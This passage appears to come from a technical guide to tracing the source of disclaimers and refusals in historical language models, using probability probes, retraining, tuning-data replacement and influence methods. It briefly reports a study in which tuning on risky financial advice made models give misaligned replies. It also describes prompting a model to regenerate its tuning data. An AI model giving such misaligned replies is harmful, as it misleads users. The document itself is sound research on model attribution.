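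These adjustments may not be enough for historical base models, whose recall of events rose sharply after tuning. An earlier OLMo checkpoint that had not seen the instruction data in the second stage of pretraining gave usable answers only 0.6 percent of the time, and adding "Okay," did not help.

### Measuring the probability of a sentence

A phrase may be too rare to appear in a few thousand outputs. A tester who has the model's weights can measure the phrase's probability directly by giving the model a context and adding up the log probabilities of the phrase's tokens. The tester can then change one feature at a time.

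To test grammatical person, one can use pairs such as "I regret that I cannot print the letter" and "The editor regrets that he cannot print the letter". Let $s_1$ be the first-person sentence, $s_3$ the third-person sentence and $c$ the context. The shift in preference between the two models is

$$\Delta = \log_2 \frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(s_1 \mid c)}{P_{\text{tuned}}(s_3 \mid c)} - \log_2 \frac{P_{\text{base}}(s_1 \mid c)}{P_{\text{base}}(s_3 \mid c)}$$

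Suppose the base model assigns 40 bits to the first-person sentence and 36 to the third-person one, where more bits mean a lower probability. The tuned model assigns them 50 and 52. Both sentences are less probable under the tuned model, but it favors the first person by 2 bits, whereas the base model favored the third person by 4. This 6-bit shift multiplies the odds in favor of the first person by 64.

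Comparing preferences is important because raw scores can change for unrelated reasons. Luo and colleagues' base model needed 1.235 bits per byte for descriptions of events before its cutoff. The version tuned on the small dataset needed 1.958, while the version tuned on the large one needed only 1.227. The small-dataset version assigned lower probability to most such text, so someone who compared its score for a single disclaimer with the base model's might wrongly conclude that post-training had suppressed the disclaimer.

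If a disclaimer came from editorial apparatus, the base model should already give the third-person version a higher probability near a title page, and post-training should change this little. If a refusal came from post-training, the relative probability of the first-person version should rise in the chat template and much less in a continued document. The tester also needs pairs about harmless subjects, such as the weather, because post-training may make "I" more common in every kind of reply. Subtracting the average shift for those pairs leaves the shift specific to refusals or warnings.

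To test position, the tester takes an old text short enough to fit in the model's context and inserts the same sentence at three places: after the title page, between two paragraphs in the middle, and after the last line. A disclaimer from apparatus should be most probable at the front or back in both models, while a scanning mark should be fairly probable on any page. Wording from post-training should be about equally probable anywhere in a document, but in a chat reply, a refusal should be most probable at the start.

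Almost any sentence becomes easier to predict after more context, so the position test is biased toward the end of the text. This can be corrected by inserting a control sentence that could appear anywhere at the same places and comparing the results. But the test can't distinguish a modern publisher's notice from a period one, since both belong at the front.

In a related comparison, Barbero and colleagues measured the probability that a maths model gave its training questions before and after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers. Many questions became more probable, some rising from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$, although the method doesn't directly train a model to reproduce questions. They caution that an exact question may stay improbable even if the model has learned that type of question. Likewise, a model may have learned to write disclaimers without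 giving the tester's wording a high probability, so it is safer to score several wordings.

### Removing or replacing the suspected text

The most direct test is to remove the suspected text, retrain and see whether the phrase disappears. For editorial apparatus, this means pretraining two models from the same starting weights, one on the full corpus and one on it without the apparatus. A third model, trained after removing the same amount of ordinary text at random, shows how much the results change when that much text is removed, whatever its content.

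Luo and colleagues removed apparatus from their corpus but did not report training a matching model with it left in. The closest experiments on pretraining text concern grammar and facts. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues removed sentences with particular grammatical features from a corpus of up to 5.6 billion tokens and retrained small models. One feature was words such as "anymore", which usually need a negative. Given pairs such as "I'm not playing anymore" and the nonstandard "I'm playing anymore", the model trained on the full corpus chose the standard sentence 86 percent of the time. The model retrained without such words did so 54 percent of the time, which is close to guessing.

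Facts were harder to remove. The team took out sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. On facts with enough support in Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. But the retrained model got 261 facts wrong that the full model had gotten right, roughly 40 percent of the full model's correct answers. It also got about 160 others right that the full model had missed, partly because removing a name also removed a plausible wrong answer. A model retrained without one disclaimer could similarly start writing another, so a tester should count each wording separately as well as cautions overall.

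Rosser and Lee's work is the closest published example for post-training. They scored about 25,000 tuning examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behavior, removed the top 10 or 25 percent, and tuned the model again. Of the seven behaviors, only refusal clearly fell more than it did when they removed examples at random. Refusal also did not increase when they tuned the model only on coding problems, and it returned when they added the refusal-related examples back.

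Removing the examples most associated with "both sides" framing reduced it no more than removing random ones, and the framing appeared even after tuning on coding problems alone. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples told users that their feelings or concerns were valid, yet removing the 10 percent most associated with this habit did not reduce it. Rosser and Lee suspect that many of these behaviors belong to an assistant persona that the model had already learned and that almost any chat training brings out.

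A drop in balanced framing after removing all the balanced examples is therefore much better evidence about its source than no change. If the framing persists, post-training may still be bringing it out. OLMo 3 had seen instruction data before the tuning began, which historical base models usually have not. Filtering worked somewhat better when Rosser and Lee started from the earlier checkpoint, so it might also work better on a historical model.

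A tester can also replace the whole tuning set instead of removing examples. Luo and colleagues used replies built from old text, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* also restricts tuning to data from before the cutoff. A fair test would tune the same base model again on modern examples. Luo and colleagues instead compared TypewriterLM with other historical models, which also differ in size and corpus.

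Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each separately on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number in a question. Models with the same instruction data should resemble each other if the biases came from tuning, while models with the same base should if they came from pretraining.

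The models grouped mainly by base model. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean clearer groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Neither grouping was very distinct. A bias in choosing between options also may not behave like a stock phrase, and Rosser and Lee's results suggest that refusal depends more on tuning than on the base model.

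The design would suit historical models well. Talkie already has a modern twin, and Luo and colleagues have published their tuning data of old replies. Someone could tune talkie and its twin on those replies, then tune both on modern ones. A disclaimer that appeared only in the twin would probably come from web text. A refusal that appeared in both models only after modern tuning would come from the modern replies. Several seeds are necessary because training runs can differ by chance.

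Replacing tuning data also takes much less computation than removing apparatus from the pretraining data. Luo and colleagues tuned on their small dataset with a single processor, but pretraining involved about 140 billion tokens. A builder could first test the effect of apparatus on a much smaller model, though a small model might not learn a rare disclaimer even with the apparatus left in.

### Estimating the influence of training examples

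Influence methods try to estimate the result of removing an example without retraining the model. They compare two gradients, which describe how small changes in the model's weights would affect its loss, or prediction error. One gradient is for the training example $z$ and the other for the phrase under investigation, $z'$. The basic formula, as Sindlinger and colleagues give it, is

$$I(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

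If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the example also makes the phrase more probable, and the score is high. The matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves as the weights change. It is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so every practical method approximates it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which it rarely has.

To trace a disclaimer, a researcher could score documents in the corpus by their estimated influence on it, then read the highest-ranked ones. Modern prefaces near the top would suggest that the disclaimer came from editorial apparatus. The same calculation on the tuning data could identify examples that encourage a refusal. Comparing scores across the two training stages would be risky because they are separate runs with different losses.

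The computation is manageable for tuning data but heavy for a corpus. Rosser and Lee needed about two hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors to score their 25,000 examples with EK-FAC, a widely used approximation. At the same rate, scoring TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens in pieces of 8,192 would take over 4,000 processor-hours. It could take more, because Rosser and Lee had trained only a small set of added weights. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that reproducing all their experiments, including training the models, would take about 730 GPU-hours. They limited the computation by using small models and scoring a sample of about 5 million sentences.

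The researchers could check the scores because they knew which sentences had taught each feature. For phrases such as "there are few", up to 86 percent of a method's ten highest-ranked sentences contained the right feature. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", BM25, the simple keyword formula, found the right sentences every time, but no other method exceeded 30 percent. For facts, the best figures were 35 percent in one corpus and 26 percent in the other.

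For some features, including reflexives, the scores worked well only when the team compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one that differed in only one way. For the same reason, a test of a first-person refusal would probably need a third-person version of it for comparison.

A high-scoring passage can affect a model's use of a phrase without containing it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to find 60,000 sentences that supported a grammatical construction but did not contain it. Retraining without them lowered accuracy by a median of 12 percentage points more than retraining without a random selection of similar sentences, so the scores had identified text that mattered. For a disclaimer, such text might include ordinary prefaces from which the model learned how editors address readers, so the top results could all be genuinely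 old.

Rosser and Lee's trial with a known answer was less encouraging. They mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, a kind of training data that makes a model misbehave on other topics too. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

| Method of choosing | Risky examples removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|---|
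| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Changes in the model's internal activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Influence scores required the most computation of any method and barely improved on random choice. For a tuning set of a few hundred thousand replies, having a language model read all of them is probably a better way to find refusals.

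Different attribution methods can also trace the same phrase to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single method may give an incomplete view of influence, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supported their preferred claim. Anyone who uses influence scores to trace a disclaimer to a particular preface should therefore check the result by retraining without that preface, at least on a small model.

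### Choosing a test

The table ranks the tests by how much they are likely to reveal for their cost.

| Rank | Open data and weights | Open weights only | Chat interface only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corpus search | Crossed comparison | Repeated questions in varied wording |
| 2 | Crossed comparison | Probability probes | Search of public collections |
| 3 | Probability probes | New tuning of the base model | None |
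| 4 | Replacement of the tuning data | Samples from the chat template | None |
| 5 | Removal of apparatus and new pretraining | Search of public collections | None |
| 6 | Influence methods | None | None |

When a model's data and weights are open, as TypewriterLM's are, a search often finds a few candidate passages within minutes, and the crossed comparison then shows which stage of training matters. New pretraining provides the strongest evidence about editorial apparatus and ranks low only because it is expensive. A builder who is about to train a new version could include a small test of this kind.

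Talkie's weights are open, but its training data was not available when Willison (2026) wrote about its release in April 2026. A search of the public collections that Levine and colleagues acknowledge, including the Harvard books, can still show that a notice was available for training, but not that it survived their filtering.

Talkie's weights may also reveal something about its tuning data. Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2 13B only the opening of the chat template and let it write both the user's turn and the reply. The resulting text was closer to the real tuning examples (average similarity 0.892) than text the model wrote from an ordinary starting token (0.857). If talkie often wrote refusals when prompted this way, its tuning data would be a plausible source. But a tester could not check talkie's samples against its tuning examples, as Barbero and colleagues could with OLMo's published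 ones.

With only a chat interface, a tester can't see the base model or remove the template, and so can run only part of the crossed comparison. The tester should first check whether the website adds its own warnings, as talkie's does. Asking the same question many times, in modern and period wording, can then show whether the phrase depends on the prompt. Asking the model to continue a title page may produce editorial apparatus, but a tuned model could also write a disclaimer there because it was trained to be cautious.
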